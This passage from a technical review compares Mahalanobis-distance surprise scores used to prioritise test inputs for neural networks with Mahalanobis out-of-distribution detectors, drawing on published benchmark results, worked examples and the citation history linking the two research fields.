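| CIFAR-10, with corrupted inputs | 48.9% | 53.0% | 57.9% | 68.9% |
| IMDB, clean | 60.4% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 73.5% |
| IMDB, with corrupted inputs | 60.8% | 64.1% | 65.2% | 68.9% |

Ordering inputs by PC-MDSA found errors earlier than a random order on every test set, but DSA always did better, and DeepGini did better than DSA. Softmax scores outperformed surprise scores by a large and statistically significant margin. DeepGini was no better than subtracting the highest softmax probability from 1, which reverses the ranking given by Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline.

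On clean MNIST, which has 10,000 test images, an APFD of 98.2% means that errors are at about position 180 in the list on average. With PC-MDSA, the average position is about 1,010. A tester with time to label only the first 200 images would find noticeably fewer errors with PC-MDSA.

The figures for CIFAR-10 are lower partly because the networks misclassified about 31% of the clean images, which limits even a perfect ordering to an APFD of about 85%. Converting the scores to AUROC removes this effect. PC-MDSA then scores about 59%, still close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with about 66% for DSA and 80% for DeepGini.

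Suppose a safety assessor, who decides whether a network is fit for use, accepts the less surprising half of the CIFAR-10 images without labelling them, as in the Hyundai simulation. If the scores of correct and misclassified images are both roughly bell-shaped, an AUROC of 59% means that about 25% of the accepted images are misclassified, compared with 31% of all the images. With DeepGini, the share would be about 12%. The assessor could claim that using PC-MDSA to choose which images to label found somewhat more errors than choosing at random, but not that the unlabelled images are safe.

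PC-MDSA is also no faster than DeepGini. On MNIST, PC-MDSA took 60 seconds and DeepGini took 1. On the film reviews, both took 3 seconds.

PC-MMDSA performed worse than PC-MDSA on all eight test sets. A likely reason is that the clusters were too small to give reliable covariance matrices, at least on MNIST, where the traces are long.

### Adversarial images as a test

Feng and colleagues had tested DeepGini on adversarial images, where its APFD exceeded 98%. Weiss and Tonella considered this test unfair to surprise scores. Many attacks change an image only until a wrong class is narrowly the most probable, which leaves the other classes with fairly high probabilities. DeepGini measures this spread, so it detects such images easily. The attacks also exploit the network's internal calculations, so the images may not resemble anything a camera would record. On corrupted digits, DeepGini's APFD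 was more than ten points lower.

Adversarial images can also put DeepGini at a disadvantage. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) used test sets in which half the inputs came from a mixture of attacks. On these sets, DeepGini's APFD was 49.6% for CIFAR-10 and 50.3% for SVHN, no better than a random order, compared with 77.2% and 88.7% on the clean images. The mixture included BIM, which may have left the networks too confident in their errors for DeepGini to detect them. The result of a comparison on adversarial images therefore depends heavily on the choice of attack.

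### Familiar inputs near a class boundary

The Mahalanobis distance misses many errors because an input can be familiar and still be hard to classify. Suppose two equally common classes follow Gaussians with means −2 and 2 and variance 1 along one direction. A trace at 0.2 is only 1.8 from the upper class's mean, but a network that assigns it to that class will be wrong 31% of the time. A trace at 4.5 is farther from that mean, at a distance of 2.5, but the chance that it belongs to the lower class is only about 15 in a billion.

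PC-MDSA ranks the trace at 4.5 above the trace at 0.2 for labeling. DeepGini gives the trace at 4.5 a score of almost 0 and the other a score of 0.43, which is the right order if both inputs come from these two classes. But if the input at 4.5 belongs to neither class, the network's answer is wrong and its softmax probability doesn't reveal the error. Clean test sets contain few such inputs, which helps explain why DeepGini does so well on them.

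DSA's sensitivity to class boundaries probably explains why it found errors earlier than PC-MDSA on all of Weiss and Tonella's test sets.

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* proposes DuFP, a method that combines an ambiguity score with an atypicality score. The ambiguity score is the probability of the most probable other class divided by that of the predicted class. The atypicality score is 1 divided by the density of the predicted class at the new trace. DuFP estimates both scores from nearest neighbours, puts their logarithms on a common scale and takes a weighted average.

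DuFP had the best APFD on 14 of 18 test sets and the second-best on the other four. It beat DeepGini by 0.5 to 4.9 points on clean data and by 15.6 points on adversarial SVHN images. This supports combining ambiguity with unfamiliarity, but isn't direct evidence for adding the Mahalanobis distance to DeepGini, because DuFP replaces both scores with new ones.

The same experiments give PC-MDSA an APFD of only 51.5% on clean CIFAR-10. This figure isn't comparable with Weiss and Tonella's 56.1%, because the researchers used PC-MDSA to maximise surprise coverage instead of labelling the most surprising inputs first. This method repeatedly picks an input from a bucket that no earlier input has covered. With 1,000 buckets, at most 1,000 inputs can add coverage, so the method has no basis for ordering the remaining 9,000. Weiss and Tonella found that ordering by the raw score often works better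 than maximising coverage.

### Choosing data for retraining

Unfamiliar inputs may be more useful than errors for improving a network, because the training set represents unfamiliar inputs poorly. To test this, Weiss and Tonella split each test set in two. They used each score to choose inputs from one part, added these inputs and their labels to the training data, retrained the network and measured its accuracy on the other part.

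PC-MDSA did better than DeepGini on the reviews that included corrupted text. Adding randomly chosen reviews to the training data raised accuracy from 80.28% to 81.45%. Choosing them by PC-MDSA instead raised it another 0.47 points, compared with 0.48 for DSA and 0.37 for DeepGini. The gap between PC-MDSA and DeepGini is a tenth of a percentage point, though Weiss and Tonella describe DeepGini as clearly outperformed here. They also report that effect sizes in the retraining experiments were generally low.

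On the digits with corruptions, by contrast, DeepGini improved on random selection by 0.89 points and PC-MDSA by only 0.04. The result on the reviews is therefore only weak evidence for using the distance to choose training data, especially as most of the improvement there came from adding reviews, however they were chosen.

### Networks without classes

DeepGini needs class probabilities, so it can't rank the inputs of a network that predicts a steering angle. *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) notes a similar limit for methods that use logits, which regression networks lack. The Mahalanobis distance needs only activation traces and a reference set, so it can also be applied to regression networks. This is the best reason for testers to keep using it despite its weaker results on classifiers.

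However, PC-MDSA also needs classes, so a tester working on regression would have to use one of the versions that ignore them. Weiss and Tonella's APFD figures don't show how well those versions find errors in regression.

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a steering task in its study of 15 selection methods. A prediction counts as wrong if it misses the true angle by more than a threshold, and the results are averaged over thresholds from 0° to 25°. The study includes the surprise scores LSA and DSA but not MDSA, so it doesn't show how well MDSA finds these errors.

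The distance also has competitors in regression. One is Monte Carlo dropout, which Feinman and colleagues used. It switches off random neurons and works whether the network predicts a class or a number, but it is slow. In Weiss and Tonella's tests on classifiers, it took 221 seconds on MNIST with 200 runs per input, almost four times as long as PC-MDSA.

### Fine-tuned image networks

Companies often fine-tune an existing network on a small amount of data from the setting where they will use it. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues studied how to choose tests for such networks. They fine-tuned classifiers on corrupted versions of four image datasets, with up to seven kinds of corruption at three levels of severity, which gave 68 networks.

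The measure of success was test relative coverage, the number of errors among the selected inputs divided by the largest number the selection could have contained. If a test set has 20 errors and the tester labels 10 inputs, finding 8 of a possible 10 errors gives 80%. Unlike APFD, test relative coverage doesn't depend on the order of the inputs the tester doesn't label.

MetaSel, the paper's own method, is a small network that learns to predict errors. Its inputs include the tested network's logits before and after fine-tuning, the differences between them, and a score from ODIN, the out-of-distribution detector that Lee and colleagues had compared with theirs. MetaSel outperformed all ten existing methods in the comparison, including MDSA.

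For moderate corruptions, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues list the best existing method in 92 combinations of network and labelling budget, with budgets from 1% to 10% of the test set. None of the three surprise scores (MDSA, LSA and DSA) came first in any combination, although DSA performed better than the other two. A method that combines softmax uncertainty with disagreement among several networks came first in 43 combinations, and two methods that use nearest neighbours came first in 42.

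MDSA ranked the MNIST test images in 1.1 seconds, about the same as DeepGini, while DSA took 165 seconds. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used only the deepest layer, which probably explains much of the difference from the 60 seconds Weiss and Tonella reported.

These results give little reason to assess a fine-tuned classifier with MDSA alone. They support using unfamiliarity as one signal among several, since removing any one of MetaSel's features, including the ODIN scores, made MetaSel less effective in preliminary tests.

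### Language models for code

Results on language models are more favourable to the distance, though less consistent. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested 17 models that classify code. They had to recognise vulnerable code, technical debt (shortcuts that make code hard to maintain), or pairs of snippets that do the same job. The table gives the average number of errors among 200 selected inputs. For all four scores, DeepEST selected the inputs, using a sampling method that favours high scores but still explores other inputs.

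| Task | Random | DeepGini | LSA | MDSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching code | 41 | 71 | 63 | 73 | 88 |
| Technical debt | 80 | 103 | 106 | 108 | 119 |
| Vulnerable code | about 77 | 95 | 77 | 71 | 75 |

The figure for random selection on vulnerable code follows from the models' average accuracy of about 62%. MDSA slightly outperformed DeepGini on two tasks but did worse than random selection on the third. MDSA's results also varied more between models. For matching code, the interquartile range was 62 errors for MDSA and 23 for DeepGini.

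MDSA would have wasted labeling effort on vulnerable code, though a tester who had tried it only on technical debt might reasonably have trusted it there. Before using it on a new task, the tester should label a small random sample and check that errors are more common among the surprising inputs.

### Predicting how many faults a test set will reveal

Judging a whole test set is a different task from finding individual errors. If a network passes every test, the assessor needs to know whether the tests could have revealed its faults. Surprise coverage was meant to help with this, but a figure such as 60% of buckets filled is hard to interpret on its own.

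Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, developed a way to translate coverage into a predicted fault detection rate:

1. Collect the training images that the network misclassifies and group them by visual features. Each group stands for one fault, on the assumption that similar images fail for the same reason.
2. Draw many random subsets of the training data, of different sizes. For each subset, calculate its coverage and the share of faults it reveals, counting a fault if the subset contains at least one image from its group.
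3. Fit a curve that predicts the share of faults from the coverage.
4. Calculate the coverage of the new test set, which needs no labels, and use the curve to predict its fault detection rate.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe coverage with all three surprise scores but tested only LSA and DSA. They used Kim and colleagues' public code, which doesn't calculate coverage for MDSA. They compared the two with input distribution coverage, which measures variety in the images themselves, and with the mutation score, which measures how well a test set detects deliberately altered copies of the network.

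On training subsets, coverage and fault detection had rank correlations of about 0.99 in all eight combinations of network and dataset. Much of this correlation could be due to subset size, since a larger subset tends to fill more buckets and reveal more faults, whatever the buckets measure. The relationship also differed between networks. With DSA, subsets that revealed almost every fault had coverage below 40% for two networks but close to 100% for another. A fixed target such as 80% coverage would therefore correspond to different levels of fault detection in different networks.

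Predicting fault detection for subsets of the test data was the harder test. Predictions from DSA coverage had a typical error of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the mutation score. LSA coverage failed at this task, and for two networks the actual fault detection rate rose more than eight times as fast as the predicted rate.

With DSA, an assessor could therefore claim that a test set will probably reveal about 70% of the known kinds of fault, plus or minus 17 percentage points. There is no such result for MDSA. MDSA often ranks inputs much as LSA does, so its coverage might fail in the same way, but a test set can fill different numbers of buckets under two measures that rank inputs similarly.

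Even the claim for DSA depends on the assumption, stated by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. The method also assigns every test error to a fault already found in training, so it can't count new kinds of fault. Adding irrelevant images, such as random noise, could raise surprise coverage without improving the test set.

Researchers continue to use coverage in 2026, though not always with the Mahalanobis distance. *ADEPT* (2026), a software framework for judging test sets, supports LSA and DSA but not MDSA. *FuzzInsight* calculates coverage from Mahalanobis distances, but uses it to guide the automatic generation of new inputs rather than to predict what errors a finished test set will reveal.

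### Estimating accuracy from a small sample

An assessor may also want to know how often the network is wrong. A sample chosen to contain many errors gives a misleading answer unless the calculation corrects for the choice. Suppose 80% of inputs have low surprise and 20% have high surprise. A tester labels 100 of each and finds 10 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. The combined sample has an error rate of 25%, but weighting each group by its true share gives

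0.8 · 10% + 0.2 · 40% = 16%

which is the correct estimate. The score only has to sort inputs into groups with different error rates, and the tester then samples at random within each group.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* tested this use on the same code models. LSA and MDSA gave more accurate estimates than the study's other five scores over all tasks and budgets from 50 to 800 labels. The next table shows the typical error, in percentage points, with 200 labels and the study's most reliable grouping method.

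| Task | Random sample | Groups by DeepGini | Groups by MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching code | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Technical debt | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Vulnerable code | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

On the technical debt task, a random sample would need roughly 370 labels to be as accurate as 200 labels grouped by MDSA. On the other two tasks, MDSA saved far fewer labels and did slightly worse than DeepGini. Other methods may be better. Zhang and colleagues, who did not test MDSA, found that choosing inputs for their variety gave better accuracy estimates than methods designed to estimate accuracy.

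When testers use MDSA to group inputs before sampling, the weighted estimate of accuracy is unbiased even if surprise is unrelated to errors, because the sampling within each group is random. An assessor could therefore report the network's accuracy with a margin of error, without showing that the activations are Gaussian or that unfamiliar inputs are usually misclassified. The estimate applies only to the collection of inputs from which the sample came.

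## Whether the two fields arrived at the same tool

Detection researchers and software testers both measure the Mahalanobis distance between an activation trace and the training traces. The testers may have arrived at this measure independently or borrowed it from Lee and colleagues, whose detector appeared two years before MDSA. Both groups may also have developed it from the earlier kernel density detector of Feinman and colleagues. That shared source explains most of what the two fields had in common in 2018. The testers' choice of the Mahalanobis distance in 2020 looks like a mostly separate decision, made knowing that it had already worked for detection.

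### Common descent

In 2018, Kim and colleagues described LSA as an extension of the method of Feinman and colleagues. Lee and colleagues compared their own detector with that method, which they criticized for relying on Euclidean distances. They made the same criticism of a newer detector by Ma and colleagues, which is based on local intrinsic dimensionality.

Both groups also used software from Ma and colleagues. Lee and colleagues used it to compute the two competing scores, and Kim and colleagues based part of their code for adversarial attacks on it. To test adversarial detection, each group fitted a logistic regression on a tenth of the test images, along with altered versions, and evaluated it on the rest. Lee and colleagues say they followed Feinman, Ma and their co-authors in this procedure.

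The two 2018 papers share five references, all about adversarial images. Kim and colleagues cite neither Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline nor ODIN, the two out-of-distribution detectors that Lee and colleagues tried to beat. Both groups therefore built on research on adversarial images, but only Lee and colleagues also built on out-of-distribution detection.

LSA also draws on older work. For the step that turns a density into a measure of rareness, Kim and colleagues cite research on patient monitoring, including a study that detected epileptic convulsions in children.

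The two papers appeared a month apart, and neither cites the other. Both have authors at KAIST, a South Korean university, but no author worked on both. The two groups could have been in contact, but a shared university is weak evidence that they were.

### Borrowing or convergence in 2020

In the Hyundai study, Kim and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues for successfully using the distance to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They therefore knew of the detector by the time they wrote the paper, which rules out complete independence. The citation doesn't show whether they got the idea from the detector or learned of the detector afterwards.

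They say they chose the distance for its speed, and they call it "a natural choice" for summarizing the training traces. They cite the general tutorial by De Maesschalck and colleagues at that point and mention the detector only afterwards, in half a sentence.

In 2012, Liparas, Angelis and Feldt published *Applying the Mahalanobis-Taguchi strategy for software defect diagnosis*. The strategy measures how abnormal a new case is by its Mahalanobis distance from a reference group of normal cases. MDSA does much the same, with training traces as the reference group. Feldt also co-wrote the 2018, 2020 and 2023 papers on surprise adequacy, so one member of the team had worked with the distance six years before it was used as a detector for neural networks.

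LSA itself provides another route to MDSA. SciPy's kernel density code gives each bump the shape of the whole cloud, so it already computes a Mahalanobis distance between the new trace and every training trace. For n training traces xᵢ with d activations each, where Σ is their covariance matrix (dividing by n),

average over i of (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ) = D(x)² + d

For example, training activations of −1 and 1 have mean 0 and variance 1. A new activation of 2 has squared distances of 9 and 1 from them. These average 5, which is the squared distance from the mean, 4, plus the variance, 1. If the bumps are wide enough, LSA depends almost entirely on this average, so it ranks inputs as MDSA does, whether or not the traces are Gaussian. Kim and colleagues do not give this derivation, but someone trying to speed up LSA could have arrived at MDSA this way without reading about detectors.

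MDSA also lacks the features that distinguish the detector from a plain Mahalanobis distance: the tied covariance, the nearest class, the perturbed input and the sum over layers. Kim and colleagues did not include the detector in their experiments either. These omissions are only weak evidence against borrowing, because there were practical reasons for them. Hyundai's images supplied thousands of pixels per class, so there was little need to pool the classes when estimating the covariance, and perturbing the input would have slowed a score that Kim and colleagues had chosen for its speed.

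MDSA is best described as a shortcut for LSA. The out-of-distribution detector probably gave the testers some confidence that the shortcut would work, but there is little sign that they took their method from it.

### Citations after 2020

The connection is harder to find in later testing papers. A 2023 article by Kim and colleagues cites 71 works, including a reprint of Mahalanobis's 1936 paper, but not the detector or the 2012 work on software defects. The article defines the adequacy of a test input as its degree of "out-of-distribution-ness", but its review of related work does not cover out-of-distribution detection. The review covers testing, earlier uses of surprise adequacy, uncertainty and active learning (choosing which data to label for training). A tester reading this article would have to follow its reference to the Hyundai study to learn of the detector.

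In their 2021 review, Weiss and colleagues also cite the Hyundai study but not the detector. Yet their own experiment tested detection, and it made no difference whether the network classified a digit correctly. They mention other detection methods, such as autoencoders (networks that learn to reconstruct their input), but say that surprise adequacy has a different goal, to judge and improve a test set.

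It is less clear whether detection researchers have borrowed ideas from testing. Weiss and colleagues found 15 papers that used surprise adequacy in experiments. Seven used it as a baseline, four to check other methods, and four as part of a new method. One of the seven introduced RAID, a detector of adversarial inputs that outperformed surprise adequacy. Kim and colleagues add five later papers. The closest to detection used DSA to find unusual cases in handwritten digits and industrial data.

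Both reviews follow citations of the 2018 paper, which doesn't contain MDSA, so they don't show whether detection researchers cite or use MDSA. Finding out would require a separate count of the papers that cite the Hyundai study.

### The two scores side by side

The table compares the 2018 detector with MDSA as testers usually apply it to classifiers.

| | Detector of Lee and colleagues | MDSA |
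|---|---|---|
| Reference class | class with the nearest mean | class that the network predicts |
| Covariance | tied | per-class |
| Layers | weighted sum over several | one |
| Additions | perturbed input | optional removal of low-variance neurons |
| Measures of success | AUROC, share of unfamiliar inputs caught | correlation with accuracy, errors found, labels saved |
| Use of the result | threshold for a warning | ranking for labelling, or coverage buckets |

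The division is not strict, since testers have also reported AUROC. But the last row leads to nearly opposite treatment of extreme inputs.

In 2023, Kim and colleagues measured coverage on handwritten digits by dividing MDSA values from 0 to 2,000 into 1,000 buckets, each 2 units wide. If the layer's 128 activations were Gaussian, 99% of familiar digits would have distances between about 9.5 and 13.2 and would fall into only three buckets. To cover more of the range, a test set needs digits that are extremely improbable under the Gaussian model. A detector would flag each of these digits as a problem, but a tester would count any that fell into a new bucket as added coverage.

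### An input on which the scores disagree

Suppose a layer has two neurons with uncorrelated activations, and the network has two equally common Gaussian classes. Class A has mean (0, 0) and a variance of 1 for both neurons. Class B has mean (6, 0) and variances of 9 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. The network puts its boundary halfway between the means, so it predicts A for the activation trace (2.9, 0).

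MDSA uses the covariance matrix of class A, which gives a squared distance of

2.9² / 1 = 8.41

In two dimensions, a member of A would be at least this far out with probability e^(−8.41/2), or 1.5%.

The tied covariance averages the two classes' variances, which gives 5 in the first direction and 1 in the second. A is also the class with the nearest mean, so the squared distance is

2.9² / 5 = 1.68

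with a tail probability of 43%. If both scores have a threshold at 5%, MDSA flags the input and the tied score accepts it.

Each answer suits its field's purpose. The trace is only about one standard deviation from the mean of B, which is ordinary for that class, so a warning about an unfamiliar input would be a false alarm. But the density of B at this point is 13 times that of A, so the input has a 93% probability of belonging to B, and the network's prediction is probably wrong. A tester looking for errors would want to label the input.

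The scores disagree only because they differ in both the covariance and the class they use. With per-class covariances and the nearest class, the squared distance would be 3.1² / 9 = 1.07, measured from B. With a tied covariance and the predicted class, it would be 1.68. Only MDSA's combination of per-class covariances and the predicted class flags the input. The disagreement also depends on the network's mistake, because the best boundary between these classes is at about 2.0, and a network with that boundary would have predicted B.

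MDSA still misses errors whose traces look typical of the predicted class, such as a member of B at (1, 0), which has a squared distance of only 1 from A.

The tied score can also flag an input that MDSA does not. The trace (13, 0) has a squared distance from B of 49 / 9 = 5.44 under MDSA (tail probability 6.6%) and 49 / 5 = 9.8 under the tied score (tail probability 0.7%), so with the threshold at 5%, only the tied score flags it. At this threshold, the tied score flags about 7% of the members of B but fewer than 2% of the members of A, because it uses the same pooled variances for both classes even though their variances differ.

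### What testers could have taken from detection research

Detection researchers had already tried the per-class covariance on image classifiers. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) compared the detector's distance using tied and per-class covariances. The per-class version did much worse on CIFAR-100, which the paper attributes to the small number of images per class. Testers who knew this result could have expected MDSA's later instability on CIFAR-100 and tried a tied version.

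*A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* also has a remedy for the choice of layer, which testers have usually made by hand. It converts the distance in each layer into a p-value, the share of familiar inputs with a distance at least as large, and combines the layers with Fisher's statistic:

F = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + …)

Fisher's method combines p-values of 0.05 and 0.20 from two layers into a statistic, F, of 9.21. If the layers were independent, a familiar input would produce an F at least this large 5.6% of the time. Layers of the same network are not independent, so a tester should compare F with its values on familiar inputs.

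With the tied covariance, this method improved on the original detector's results by 2.82% without perturbing inputs or using examples of unfamiliar ones. Randomly selecting channels improved it further, but the paper reports this gain only for the best selection rate, so a user can't count on one that large.

The p-values could also replace the arbitrary upper bound in surprise coverage. A tester could use 100 buckets that each contain 1% of familiar inputs. Coverage would then show whether a test set represents the whole range of familiar inputs. However, all extreme inputs would share the last bucket, so the tester would need to count them separately.

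Lee and colleagues also gave some CIFAR-10 training images random labels before training the network, and in a separate test used fewer training images. The distance still detected unfamiliar images well, while ODIN and the softmax baseline got worse. Companies' own data often contain wrong labels, so software testers have good reason to repeat the label test with MDSA, especially since each of its covariance matrices is estimated from far fewer traces.

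Software testers adopted the simplest method from out-of-distribution detection research, the highest softmax probability. Weiss and Tonella included it in their comparison, but not a Mahalanobis score with a tied covariance.

### What detection researchers could have taken from testing

The worked example suggests that a detector could compute the distance to the predicted class as well as to the nearest one, and treat a large gap between them as a sign of a possible error. This needs no further pass through the network and no new matrices. It would also give operators some information about errors on familiar inputs, which the distance to the nearest class often misses.

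Testers have also studied how to choose a smaller set of training traces. Weiss and colleagues compared three methods for DSA: sampling at random, taking the least surprising traces first to avoid noise, and leaving out near-duplicates. Random sampling was the simplest and detected corrupted digits slightly better than the other two. This result could help users of nearest-neighbour detectors, which have to store and search the training traces. For a Mahalanobis score, the other two methods also risk distorting the estimated variances. Taking the least surprising traces makes them too small, and removing near-duplicates from dense regions tends to make them too large.

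Surprise coverage could help researchers design detection benchmarks. They usually choose whole collections of unfamiliar images and label each collection near or far. Dividing the images into buckets by distance, as surprise coverage does, would show whether a benchmark contains many borderline cases or mostly easy ones. The distances should be computed with a different network or score than the one under test, because a detector's own distances would make the images it misses look familiar.

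Some research already combines methods from both fields. For example, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compare MDSA with a test selector that uses ODIN scores. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* compares the two kinds of covariance, but only for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Neither paper tests both kinds of covariance on both detection and error finding. Weiss and Tonella's experiment could do so with only small changes, since its larger test sets already mix clean and corrupted inputs. Researchers would add a tied covariance and score every input against both the predicted and the nearest class. For each version, they would report the AUROC for separating corrupted inputs from clean ones and the APFD for finding errors.
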